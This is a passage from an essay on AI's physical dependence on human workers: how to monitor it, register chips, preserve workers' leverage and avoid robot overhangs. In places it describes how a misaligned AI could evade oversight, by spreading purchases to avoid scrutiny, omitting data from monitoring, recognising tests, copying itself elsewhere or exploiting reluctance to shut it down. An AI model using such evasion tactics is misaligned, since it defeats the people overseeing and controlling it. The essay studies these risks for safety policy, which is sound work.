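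None of these is a minimum. To find one, a researcher would first have to choose how long the campus must keep running. It might run for a day with almost nobody there, but to run for a year it would need people to fix the cooling and wiring. To run for ten years it would also need new chips, and therefore the fabs, equipment makers and mines that chip production depends on. It would need some of its builders too. Abilene had more than 6,400 of them on site each day in 2025.

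The researcher would then estimate how many workers the site needs in each job. *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026) lists technicians, facilities engineers, security guards and logistics staff at Oracle's sites. Suppose, for illustration, that Abilene's 1,700 workers were 1,000 technicians, 400 engineers, 200 guards and 100 logistics staff. If the site could do without guards for a year, and could manage with half the technicians by leaving some broken servers unrepaired, its minimum would be 1,000 people.

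People outside the fence are harder to count. If a gas plant with 60 workers sends a tenth of its electricity to the campus, the campus's minimum has to include all 60, because six people cannot run the plant, even though an economist dividing up labour costs would assign only six to the campus. But those 60 could also supply nine other data centres, so adding up every site's minimum would count them ten times. Counting the people a fab depends on would involve a much longer list of suppliers, and would also require finding out which engineers know things that nobody has written down.

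Even a careful count of the jobs people still do would not show whether AI could do them. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2025* (2025), most operators would let AI analyse sensor data and predict maintenance, but would not let it control equipment, change configurations or manage staff. People therefore still do some jobs because operators don't trust AI with them. If operators changed their minds, the number of these jobs could fall within months without any new technology.

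### Signals between counts

A full count would take a long time and soon go out of date, so monitors would also need faster signals. The data for the likeliest ones are scattered:

| Signal | Who holds the data today | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot output and repairs | Manufacturers and owners; Epoch AI estimates output | Companies buy robots for research or show |
| Unattended hours in fabs and data centres | Operators, in shift rosters, door records and maintenance logs | Staff shortages, or engineers working remotely |
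| AI-run purchasing | Buyers, suppliers and banks | Ordinary office automation |
| Unexplained construction or power use | Permit offices, utilities, satellite companies and intelligence agencies | Military sites, factories or cryptocurrency mines |

How robots are repaired would be a better indicator of self-sufficiency than how many are made, because robots increase the need for human workers if people must maintain them and reduce it if they can repair one another. The staffing of robot factories is another indicator. Epoch AI estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, or 4 to 12 for every thousand robots made annually. If output kept rising while that ratio fell far below 4, robots would probably be doing much of the building.

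The longest time a data center runs without human help, on site or remote, would be a better measure of self-sufficiency than whether it runs unattended overnight, since an engineer may be on call at home. More than half of respondents to Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) had trouble finding qualified candidates, so operators may lengthen the time between interventions whether or not AI is ready.

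Monitors can check who approves each purchase and whether the buyer has a use for it. An AI that manages a data centre's stores would normally order fans, but if it ordered ten years' supply of transformers, someone should ask why. An AI that wanted to avoid scrutiny could spread the orders across many firms. Payrolls may give an earlier warning, because Forethought expects AI to direct human workers before it has robot factories.

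Outsiders already track data center construction. By September 2026, Epoch AI's public tracker, *AI data centers*, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI finds the sites through news, company announcements and satellite images, then studies permits and disclosures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends the images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not reliable enough alone. The tracker still misses more than half of AI computing power, and 404 Media reports Epoch AI's warning that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. Epoch AI also warns that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it.

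### Registering and inspecting chips

Governments could require much of this information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. A body that knew where the chips were would also know how large an AI population people were maintaining, although the treaty was not written to preserve physical dependence.

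Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would give each cluster's location and the type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of its chips, and countries would update it at least every 90 days. Clusters of this size could operate only at declared sites. Moving any AI chips would require 14 days' notice and official approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. That rule would matter for self-sufficiency because an AI without a chip factory would have to run on stored and salvaged chips.

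Inspectors would also follow new chips from the fab to the data centre, and any fab they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. At the data centres they could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the declarations. The register would not list workers, but inspectors already on site could easily count them.

Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because so few companies make advanced chips. This would also make it easier to notice an AI trying to build its own fab, since it would need lithography machines from ASML, and the coalition would have to approve every sale of chipmaking equipment.

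Existing chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily locate a cluster of 100,000 chips and probably one of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to locate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking suppliers' records, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips, and examining building designs for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. It warns that companies are getting better at spreading AI training over many small clusters. Whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose these clusters.

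### Conditions on electricity

A large data centre usually needs a grid connection, which gives governments another point of oversight. Before approving a connection, they could require the operator to disclose which AI systems will run there, who the customers are and how the site can be shut down. Auditors would check the answers, and the operator would have to report major changes. Hydro-Québec already has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining and can impose different costs on a customer who connected for another purpose and is found mining. The European Union requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use every year.

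Such rules would exist to let authorities see large AI systems and interrupt them in an emergency. Google has already agreed with American utilities to cut up to a gigawatt of data-centre demand at critical times, though only to protect the grid. To track physical dependence as well, authorities could use the application form to ask how many people work each shift, how long the site would run if nobody came in, and whether it could restart after a power cut without human help.

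Some new sites will hardly use the grid. Oracle's planned campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, will have its own gas turbines and run independently of the local grid. Regulators would have to attach conditions to generators and fuel supplies too, or operators could avoid oversight by generating their own power.

Power use is also a poor way to detect small sites. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 1,000 H100s or their equivalent draw about one megawatt, and from outside that demand looks the same as that of a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. Utilities in a hostile country might refuse to share their data anyway. Power records are most useful when combined with aerial images, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of electricity.

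Even big sites may become easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply. The computing that chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so at that rate the same computing would need about 12 megawatts after five years. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or cameras could reveal a data center hidden on the sea floor.

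A data centre is much easier to hide than a production chain, and AI would need the whole chain to be self-sufficient. It is more likely to become self-sufficient in plain sight, as companies automate mines, chip factories and power stations for ordinary commercial reasons.

### The ambiguous period

Even good records would not show exactly when AI stopped needing its last human workers, so they would not end the ambiguous period that Cotra expects. Planned Obsolescence uses AI research to explain why the moment is easy to miss. No company would hand its research to AI as soon as AI could barely manage it alone, because people would still do it far better. Cotra thinks that today's agents would probably get stuck within weeks if left to themselves, but she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that they could already make slow progress. If it is this hard to judge whether AI can manage alone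 in work done on computers, it will be harder still in physical work such as running a copper mine.

The obvious way to test whether AI systems are self-sufficient is to send all the human workers home and see whether the systems keep running. One data centre could try this for a week, but a week is too short to learn much about parts that wear out over ten years, and no government would stop the world's chip production to test the whole supply chain. If a test succeeded, any misaligned AI would also learn that it could manage without people.

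Laboratory tests are not yet a good substitute. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research group on the safety of AI-controlled machines, write that nobody can yet test such systems robustly at scale, because the AI may recognise a simulation as a test and realistic trials are expensive. They also say that people lose their practical understanding of a process once machines take it over. A power station might therefore still employ a full crew who no longer know how to run it.

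Planned Obsolescence offers no way to resolve the ambiguity. Following Cotra's advice to put safeguards in place early would mean acting when experts start to disagree about the last workers, without waiting for them to agree.

### Progress that leaves no trace

Software can improve without any change that a satellite or a meter would detect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,000 in about two years and 100 in just over four. The cluster needed would shrink from one that inspectors can probably find to one that they probably cannot. A single invention can also cut the computing needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold.

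Better software would also allow the same AI population to run on fewer chips, so fewer people would be needed to supply them. A software update could enable robots that companies already owned to repair one another. Monitors who counted only machines would miss both changes.

Scher and colleagues respond by proposing to restrict the research itself. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do it, few enough for inspectors to interview and for whistleblower schemes to cover. They dislike restricting research and accept that it is controversial, but argue that without restrictions governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Their chip inspection system therefore depends in the long run on the research restrictions, which are the part of the treaty scientists are most likely to oppose.

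Monitors would probably need AI to sort through satellite images, purchase orders and robot logs. A misaligned AI could leave out whatever it wanted to hide, and misalignment is hard to detect. Older arms treaties suggest some checks that do not depend on AI. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspectors to weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles leaving former missile plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency relies partly on more than 23,000 seals. A person at a factory gate can count the workers on each shift. Such checks could work for a few hundred fabs and large data centres, but nobody could check millions of purchase orders by hand.

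### What a threshold would trigger

Monitoring only helps if someone acts on the results. If the number of essential workers fell below an agreed level, governments might publish the finding, send more inspectors, stop new robots from entering fabs and power stations, or require companies to keep people trained in certain jobs. A stronger response could be modelled on the draft treaty, which would make owners switch off any group of chips if inspectors could not verify what it was doing. The head of the treaty's technical body could also tighten some limits immediately, for up to thirty days, before the leading governments had to approve the change.

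However, those limits apply to computing and research, not to the number of workers AI needs. Scher and colleagues also acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist. Companies have been vague even about simpler promises. Wiblin, introducing an interview recorded in October 2025, said AI companies had promised to redirect resources to safety when AI began to speed up its own development, but none had committed a specific share of its AI labour. A commitment tied to the minimum human workforce would need a reliable estimate of its size, and Cotra's figure of tens of millions is only a guess.

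The threshold would also have to allow for slow governments. If the number of essential workers halves at a steady rate, then:

threshold = danger level × 2^(response time ÷ halving time)

Suppose the number of people AI needs halves every year, and governments want to act before it falls to 10,000. If they take four years to respond, they would have to set the threshold at 160,000. If they take eight years, they would have to set it at 2.56 million.

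The formula fails if the decline is sudden, as it might be if Lee is right about robots. A threshold based on headcount would then give almost no warning, so governments would do better to act on how long robots work between repairs and who repairs them.

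## Whether people in key industrial jobs would hold real power over AI

If monitoring showed that AI depended on fewer and fewer workers, governments could require companies to keep people in certain jobs even after machines could do them. The obvious candidates are power-plant and grid operators, fab technicians, data-centre staff and builders. These people could stop work if AI systems began to act dangerously, and a misaligned AI that expected this would have a reason to behave safely.

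How quickly a refusal would affect AI depends on the job. The times in this table are rough judgements.

| Who stops work | Effect on AI | How soon | What else suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-plant and grid operators | Data centres lose power once their backup fuel runs out | Hours to days | Homes, hospitals, water supply |
| Data-centre staff | Failed cooling and servers stay broken | Weeks to months | Banks and other users of the same buildings |
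| Fab technicians | No new chips, though old ones keep running | Years | Makers of phones, cars and computers |
| Builders | No new sites, though existing ones keep running | Only growth stops | Other construction |

The workers who could stop AI fastest would also do the most harm to everyone else.

### What people still do in 2026

In chip fabs, machines already move the wafers and do much of the core production. People still maintain the equipment, supply parts and look after the buildings, according to a November 2026 report in the South Korean newspaper ETNews. Samsung has set up a robotics team to automate this work. It plans to choose partner companies by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots into its fabs from 2028. The robots will probably take on preventive maintenance first, as Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment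 maintenance*.

Samsung also wants fewer visits from its suppliers' technicians. Saleem (2026), in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, describes a platform that shares live production data with about 60 partners, mostly equipment makers, so that they can diagnose faults remotely. Samsung wants a fab without people by 2030, about two years after the first robots arrive. That is very little time if Lee is right about how much of the engineers' knowledge is unwritten. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance to pave way for unmanned fabs*, reports that the three rivals are working on a common charging standard for fab robots. They evidently expect to use many robots, but agreeing on a charger is much easier than building a robot that can service a lithography machine.

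Uptime Institute found that most data-centre operators don't yet trust AI to control equipment. For power grids and other critical infrastructure, *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) recommends deliberately keeping limits on AI's control. It argues that AI can help these systems withstand a crisis only if people keep using their own judgement, with closer human oversight where AI has more freedom to act.

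Builders are still the largest group at a new site. CSIS's figures imply that a one-gigawatt site and its power supply would take roughly 11,000 person-years to build, or about 5,500 people working for two years. Electricians would do about 900 of the 5,000 person-years on the data centre itself. In CSIS's scenarios, the United States would need between 63,000 and 140,000 additional skilled workers by 2030, and many experienced ones will retire before then. Instructors are also scarce, because an electrician with data-centre experience can earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year in the field but often only $50,000 to $70,000 teaching.

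### When a job gives leverage

AI is still "wholly dependent on human labor", according to Jacobin's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice Problem in the Age of AI* (2026), but few of the people who do that labour can influence what AI does. Workers have leverage if they can refuse to work, cannot be replaced quickly, understand what they are helping to do, and can act together in large enough numbers.

A maintenance engineer in one of Samsung's memory-chip fabs meets most of these conditions. Engineers can legally strike, their skills take years to learn, and many belong to a union. A data-centre worker who swapped parts while an AI gave instructions through an earpiece could also quit, but the AI could direct a replacement the same afternoon. The worker might not know what the part does, and might never meet the people who do the same job elsewhere. A law that kept both of them employed would preserve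 far more leverage in the fab than in the data centre.

Samsung's workers showed this year how much such leverage can be worth. Their union threatened a general strike from 21 May, and its chairman, Choi Seung-ho, had told a rally that an 18-day strike would cost Samsung 18 trillion won in operating profit. Samsung settled on 20 May, Kwon (2026) reported for the Korean news site inews24. Choi later told parliament that the union had not bargained on the premise of a strike. Saleem describes an agreement under which memory-chip workers share a bonus equal to 10.5% of operating profit. With an expected profit of about 300 trillion won this year, the bonus would be 31.5 trillion won, or about $400,000 per memory-chip worker. That is more for one year than Choi said the strike would cost. Samsung may have feared a longer strike or expected to pay part of the money anyway.

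The workers used their leverage to get a share of the profits, which gives them a reason to want the AI boom to continue. Their bonus depends on profits staying above 200 trillion won a year until 2028 and above 100 trillion from 2029 to 2035, so a strike to restrain AI would put that money at risk.

They also cannot tell when to hold such a strike. A fab engineer understands why a machine spoils wafers but doesn't know which AI system will run on the finished chips, or whether that system is misaligned. A data-centre technician sees the racks and cables but not what the AI systems running on them are doing. For these jobs to serve as a safeguard, someone who tests AI systems will have to warn the workers, and the workers will have to believe the warning.

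### Why institutions serve people

Keeping people needed might protect them even if they never went on strike. Jan Kulveit and co-authors argued in January 2025 that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they rely on human labour and thought. A government that needs workers and soldiers has reason to educate them and listen to them. If AI did their work, the government could neglect them even if every AI obeyed its orders. Kulveit and co-authors therefore think that making each AI system do what its designers want would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the institutions they live under.

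Fisher's *Liberty by Design* describes how this restraint works inside an organisation. Companies often avoid breaking the law because employees might refuse to take part or might tell the public. Most soldiers would not fire on civilians even if ordered to, which makes it harder for a commander to stage a coup. A fully automated company or army would have no such employees or soldiers. Borretti's *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* makes a similar point about countries, where people can in effect veto a political order by refusing to work.

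Leicht's *AI & Jobs* describes optimists who think people would have little need for this kind of power to defend their share, because full automation would produce enough for everybody. They may be right about how much would be produced, but whoever controls the machines would still decide who gets it.

Mohseni's bargaining model shows how much dependence would be enough to protect people from an AI that cares nothing for them. Suppose AI makes resources in human hands s times as productive as before. People then need a share of only 1/s to be as well off as they were without AI. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its output that it could still produce without human cooperation. Both sides can gain from a deal only if:

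θ < 1 − 1/s

The formula assumes that a share of 1/s is also enough to sustain the workers and their institutions. If AI doubled productivity, people would need half of all resources, so θ would have to stay below 0.5. If it raised productivity tenfold, they would need a tenth, and θ could be as high as 0.9. But Mohseni finds that people can end up worse off even below this limit if the AI gains enough bargaining power in other ways, for example by being more patient or acting faster.

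The model offers some support for protecting a few key jobs. The important quantity is how much output would be lost if people left, so a small crew that no machine could replace might hold θ near zero. But a small crew can also keep the gains for itself. Kwon reports that workers in Samsung's phone and television division got a one-off payment of 6 million won each, a hundredth of the expected bonus for memory-chip workers. By Kulveit and co-authors' argument, a state that needed only 50,000 technicians would have good reason to please them, but much less reason to please anyone else.

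### Ways the safeguard could fail

A company could obey a law that requires a human role in automated decisions by keeping people in jobs where they only carry out an AI's instructions. American states are already writing such laws. The Social Science Research Council's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* found that bills variously require "review", "meaningful review" or "involvement". A 2025 Virginia law bans AI from making critical decisions in criminal justice without human involvement. If a similar law applied to power stations, a company might satisfy it by paying someone to click "approve". Sienicki and Sienicki argue that reviewers need enough information, competence and time, and a practical ability to refuse. A stricter law could require the crew to know how to run the plant without AI, and protect anyone who refused an instruction.

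Even a well-trained crew will forget skills it never uses, so it would need regular practice. A crew could run one power station without AI for a day every month, and inspectors could check that it succeeded. This would reduce efficiency somewhat, and a one-day exercise would not prepare people for faults that appear once in five years. Companies would also have to keep training apprentices, because new workers learn much of a trade on the job from experienced ones. If companies stopped for a decade, they might have nobody left who could teach new workers.

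Employers also have a strong incentive to stop depending on people who can shut them down. Saleem and the Taiwanese outlet TechNews both present Samsung's plan for unmanned fabs as a way to escape the union's power. That is their interpretation, and a platform that already had 60 partners in June was probably under way before the May agreement. Because the bonus is a fixed share of profit, replacing workers would not obviously reduce it before 2035, but it would make it harder for the union to win another bonus.

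A company that kept its workers as a precaution might lose business to one that did not. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls this the default outcome. He argues that at every level, those who hand more over to AI beat those who hold back, and each handover gives AI control of more resources. Rules that bind all competitors would remove much of this pressure, but they would have to apply across borders, since Korean, American and Taiwanese fabs sell to the same customers.

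An online commenter in *The benevolence of the butcher* doubts that people who had failed to stop advanced AI would suddenly agree to stop robots, and finds it ironic that automation might send people back to the fields and mines to stay relevant. Protecting a few skilled jobs would require much less of people than returning to that work, though someone would still have to do a job that a machine could do more safely or cheaply.

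Stopping AI might also do society too much harm. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can have the authority and the physical means to switch off a system but find it very hard to do so because it has no other way to do its work. If hospitals, payments and deliveries all depended on AI, grid operators would be reluctant to cut its power, and a misaligned AI could count on their reluctance.

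Sienicki and Sienicki propose making a stop less disruptive in advance, with independent fallback systems, people who still know the work, and tested procedures for changing over. A shutdown plan would specify what to stop, who can order it and which services must continue by other means. A hospital might keep paper records and local computers, while a data centre could stop training new models long before it cut off anything a hospital used. The fallback must not rely on the AI it replaces, because a second copy of the same system would keep services running but make the system harder to stop.

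Fallbacks would help even if nobody used them. In Mohseni's model, people who stand to lose more if bargaining fails have to accept worse terms. A country that had practised living without AI for a month could make a more credible threat than one that had never tried it.

### Contracts that limit automation

American dockworkers have already won contractual limits on automation. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents workers at ports on the East and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024. In February 2025 its members ratified a six-year contract that runs until 30 September 2030. It bars fully automated terminals and equipment, but lets employers introduce some semi-automated machinery if they protect jobs.

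The contract covers many employers along two coasts, so a port there cannot gain an advantage over its neighbours by automating fully. Ships also have to unload somewhere, whereas a customer of a striking chip company could try to buy from a rival overseas. Fab workers would therefore need agreements at several companies, perhaps in several countries, to get comparable protection.

The dockworkers' limits expire in 2030 unless the union wins them again, which will be harder if fewer people work at the ports by then. The contract also protects jobs without giving dockworkers any say over how AI is used. A similar contract for power stations or fabs would work as a safeguard only if it specified when workers may refuse to keep AI running and protected the skills they would need to run the site without it.

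Unions do not always stay strong after a victory. *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks* (Fan, 2026) reports that the union lost its majority status when its membership fell sharply after the talks. A government can also narrow what workers may strike over. Kwon reports that South Korea's labour ministry has since issued guidance that bonuses tied to a percentage of profit cannot be the subject of a labour dispute.

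But the agreement also encouraged other workers. The Straits Times' *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) describes protests and strikes spreading to carmakers and heavy industry, with unions demanding protection from AI as well as larger bonuses. Demands for protection from AI could preserve some of AI's physical dependence on people, even if the workers only meant to protect their jobs.

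### Turning labour unrest into a ban

Some philosophers want to use workers' anger to stop advanced AI. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred respond to a proposal by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne to use AI accidents to win support for a ban on dangerous research. Sterri and Skjelbred object that a small accident might look like a fixable fault, a huge one might come too late, and a deceptive AI might cause no accidents until it could win. They argue that mass unemployment would be harder to explain away, and that small businesses threatened with ruin by AI could then join unions in pressing governments around the world to enforce a ban.

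The plan requires rapid job losses. If they came slowly, displaced workers might find other jobs or blame themselves, and governments could calm them with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, people worried about AI might support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections and a basic income.

They admit that this is ethically dubious, but think it less objectionable than letting accidents happen, since society generally lets companies replace workers with machines. Sudden unemployment could also bring authoritarian governments to power, raise tensions between countries, or leave skilled people angry enough to misuse AI. They doubt that a ban on using AI at work would be better, because research could continue during the ban and companies might release much more capable systems all at once when it ended.

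The plan might also fail if the public learned of it. Workers would probably not trust allies who had helped put them out of work, so some campaigners would have to speed up automation while others built coalitions with unions. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that it is an open question whether anyone could organise this in secret.

Their plan also conflicts with keeping people in key jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred would, for a time, oppose protections like the dockworkers' contract. If rapid automation reached fabs and power stations, it would remove the workers whose strikes could do most to stop AI. Supporters of a later ban would have to rely on votes and protests.

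The workers with the strongest grievance against AI may not have the most leverage over it. If AI automates office work before physical work, as Kokotajlo and others expect, clerks and programmers will lose their jobs while electricians have more work than they can handle. Unemployed office workers could vote for a ban, but they could not shut down a data centre by refusing to work. Electricians could refuse to build data centres, though they would have little reason to while their wages were rising fast.

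A labour backlash could also come too late, after AI was able to attempt a takeover. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will stop paying for better models unless companies first earn money from existing ones, so widespread automation should come before the most dangerous AI. But companies could earn that money from office work, or use AI mainly to speed up their own research, without putting enough people out of work to start a mass movement. If a ban came in time, unions would still have to let alignment research continue, and Sterri and Skjelbred warn that workers might come to see this research as a step towards the machines that would replace them.

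## Whether slowing robots lowers the danger or postpones it

Any limit on robots, chips or AI research may end, since a new government can repeal it or a country can secretly break it. If companies have kept improving their designs or stockpiling machines in the meantime, progress may then jump. Researchers call this unused capacity an overhang. A limit that leaves a large overhang only postpones the danger, and may make it worse by giving people less time to react.

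The most detailed version of this objection concerns chips. In July 2026 Forethought published *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* by Tom Davidson, one of its researchers. Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A, but fears that it would fill the world with chips that could power the intelligence explosion it is meant to prevent. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI so quickly that humans lose control of its progress.

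### How a pause could speed AI up

Plan A holds back AI software from about 2030 but lets countries keep building data centres. In the plan, the world's AI computing power grows about fivefold a year until 2033 and more slowly after that. By Davidson's reckoning, it rises about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so:

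speed-up by 2033 = 5² = 25

speed-up by 2040 = 5⁴ = 625

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033, and about 14 hours in 2040.

These figures assume that more chips speed up everything, but some experiments take a fixed time however many chips a company has. If 5% of the year went to waiting for such experiments, the explosion would take about 32 days in 2033 and 19 days in 2040. Both are much longer than 14 hours, but still give governments very little time to agree on a response.

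Banned software would add to the overhang. Under Plan A, companies must publish the new methods they discover, and governments decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned methods almost at once. The number of companies and countries with enough chips to do this would also grow through the 2030s, and each would have to worry that another might do it first.

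How much this matters depends on what would happen without the plan. Davidson says that if an uncontrolled explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a chip shortage would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction were only 10%, Plan A could create a danger that would not have existed. However, a deal that lasted until 2040 would give researchers ten years to learn about alignment before any explosion began.

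### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A relies on each side's power to destroy the other's new data centres, an arrangement its designers call mutually assured compute destruction. American companies would build theirs in a country such as Mongolia, and Chinese companies in one such as Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival government kept sending them a coded message. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would use both methods, in case someone found a way around the codes. He thinks seizing a data centre in Mongolia would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at one in Northern Virginia.

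Davidson doubts that the rival would notice cheating in time. If an intelligence explosion took less than a day, a daily inspection could come too late. The cheating country could also keep copying its new AI to other places to stay ahead even if it lost its data centres. It might use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests designing all AI systems to refuse such work.

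Kokotajlo would have research data centres publish their activity live, so that rival companies and foreign governments could monitor it alongside official inspectors. This would be much faster than a monthly audit if someone understood the records within hours.

Hidden data centres are less of a worry, at least at first. By an estimate in Astral Codex Ten, inspectors could find 98.5% of chips. If those chips could produce superintelligence in a year, the rule of five implies that the missing 1.5% would take almost nineteen years. Kokotajlo accepts that a secret project could become dangerous over decades, and it might go faster by stealing other people's methods.

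A rival that noticed cheating would still have to act quickly, because the cheating country might already have disabled the codes and be flying in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson therefore suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centres. A third power would complicate this. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within China's reach, and the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

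Davidson is most concerned that nobody would go through with destroying the data centres. Fear of retaliation deters a nuclear attack, but here it would protect a country that broke the deal, because its rival would be afraid to respond. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres only by losing its own, and it would fall further behind. In Plan A's version of 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. After the destruction, only the chips that each country stores out of the other's reach would be left, and the American lead in those is ten to one.

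Kokotajlo agrees that the cost of destroying data centres would be huge, and he wants it to be, so that no government does it over a tariff. He thinks a sufficiently frightened government still would. He can also imagine an American president who believes that superintelligence is now safe, and other countries that have doubts, but not enough to wreck their own economies. Those countries would let the Americans go ahead and hope for the best. Kokotajlo considers even this better than the present race, because several years of slower work would have come first. But the plan would then depend on officials judging the risk correctly, and he worries most about their mistakes.

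Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would remove human hesitation, but it would also give AI control of weapons before anyone was sure that AI was aligned, and a false alarm could be catastrophic.

### Why the robots would have to go too

Destroying the cheating country's data centres would achieve little if it could soon replace them. Davidson points out that its rivals would also have to destroy its chip factories and the robots that could build new ones. Plan A puts chip factories and robots in zones that the other side can easily attack, but by then they would make up most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and Davidson expects far stronger pressure to spare a whole economy.

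This destruction would restore AI's physical dependence on people. Any AI that survived on stored chips would again need people to mend power lines and build factories, and those people would have to know how. Vermeer and colleagues warn that after an attack by hijacked robots, trained repair workers might be scarce if robots had taken over their jobs. The same shortage would follow if governments destroyed the robots on purpose. A country that wanted the option of destroying its robots would need to keep crews who could work without them.

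### What a limit on robots leaves behind

Davidson's reasoning favours limiting how many robots exist over limiting what they may do, because a country with few robots when a limit ends still has to build more before AI can take over the mines and power stations, while a country with millions of robots kept out of fabs by law only has to repeal that law.

| Policy | What a country has when the policy ends | Overhang |
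|---|---|---|
| Low cap on the number of robots | Few robots, but better designs | Moderate |
| Low cap on robots, gears and robot factories | Few robots and few ways to make more | Smaller |
| Plan A's cap of fourfold growth a year | 80 million American robots by 2032, with more each year | Large |
| Ban on robots in fabs and power stations | Many robots doing other work | Large |
| Limits on robots' software | Many robots that need only an update | Large |
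| Laws that keep people in jobs machines could do | Trained workers, but perhaps also idle machines | Depends on the machines |

Even a strict cap on the number of robots leaves some overhang, because engineers keep improving robot designs while the cap is in place. Suppose that a country has a million robots and that AI would need 100 million to be self-sufficient. If the number doubled every year, the country would reach 100 million in 6.6 years. Now suppose that it freezes the number at a million for ten years, and that by the end better designs have cut the doubling time to three months. It would reach 100 million 20 months after the freeze ended, or 11.7 years from now. The ten-year freeze would have delayed self-sufficiency by only about five years, and the final build-up would be four times faster than without the freeze.

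Twenty months is still much longer than two weeks. Robots need factories, which take months to build, so governments would have more warning if a limit on robots were broken than if a limit on AI software were. A limit on robots could also help if the limit on software failed. A superintelligence that arrived in a world with a few million robots would still need people, while one that arrived in Plan A's world, with hundreds of millions of robots, might not.

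Robot designs may also improve more slowly while few robots are at work. The American technology venture-capital firm a16z argues in *america cannot lose the robotics race* that robots in use produce the data that makes the next robots better. The firm is warning against falling behind, but if it is right, a cap covering every country would also slow the growth of the overhang. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) expects simulated practice to contribute too, which a cap on real robots would not limit.

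### Rivals that do not slow down

a16z's argument has more force against a country that limits robots alone. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), factories in China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, which was 59% of the world total and 20% more than the year before. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of them. The figures come from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body known as the IFR. The IFR estimated that China's installations were about ten times those of the United States.

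China's lead in humanoids is larger, though counts differ. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports more than 19,000 Chinese shipments in the first half of the year, a figure attributed to the market researcher IDC. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a Chinese industry group's count of more than 40,000, or 97% of the world total. The rest of the world shipped about 5,400 humanoids by the first count and only about 1,200 by the second, so the two counts probably define humanoids or shipments differently. On either count, China shipped more humanoids in six months than Epoch AI thinks the whole world made in 2025.

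An American limit would do little by itself, because the United States accounts for only about 6% of the industrial robots installed each year. Halving its installations would reduce the world total by about 3%, and a misaligned AI could just as well use robots in China to become self-sufficient. China has no plans to slow down. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes a five-year plan to 2030 that makes robots a main driver of economic growth.

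The natural reply is that China and the United States should limit robots together. China leads in robots and the United States in AI chips, so each has something to offer. thezvi cites critics who think that China would never sign a deal that kept it behind in AI, and that the United States would insist on staying ahead. Trading robots for chips might narrow that gap, but it would also change who would win if the deal collapsed. Davidson worries that Plan A would let China nearly catch up in chips and AI methods while keeping its industrial advantage, and that a race from that position could end with a single dictator ruling the world. A joint cap on robots would reduce China's advantage, so Americans have a reason to want one and China has a reason to refuse.

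Negotiators may have time to agree on a cap. The IFR expects China's industrial robot market to grow by only 5 to 10% a year until 2029. At 10%, it would take about seven years to double. The market for humanoids is growing much faster, but none of the proposed caps would soon have to limit the types of robot most common in factories today.

### Lost wealth and care for the old

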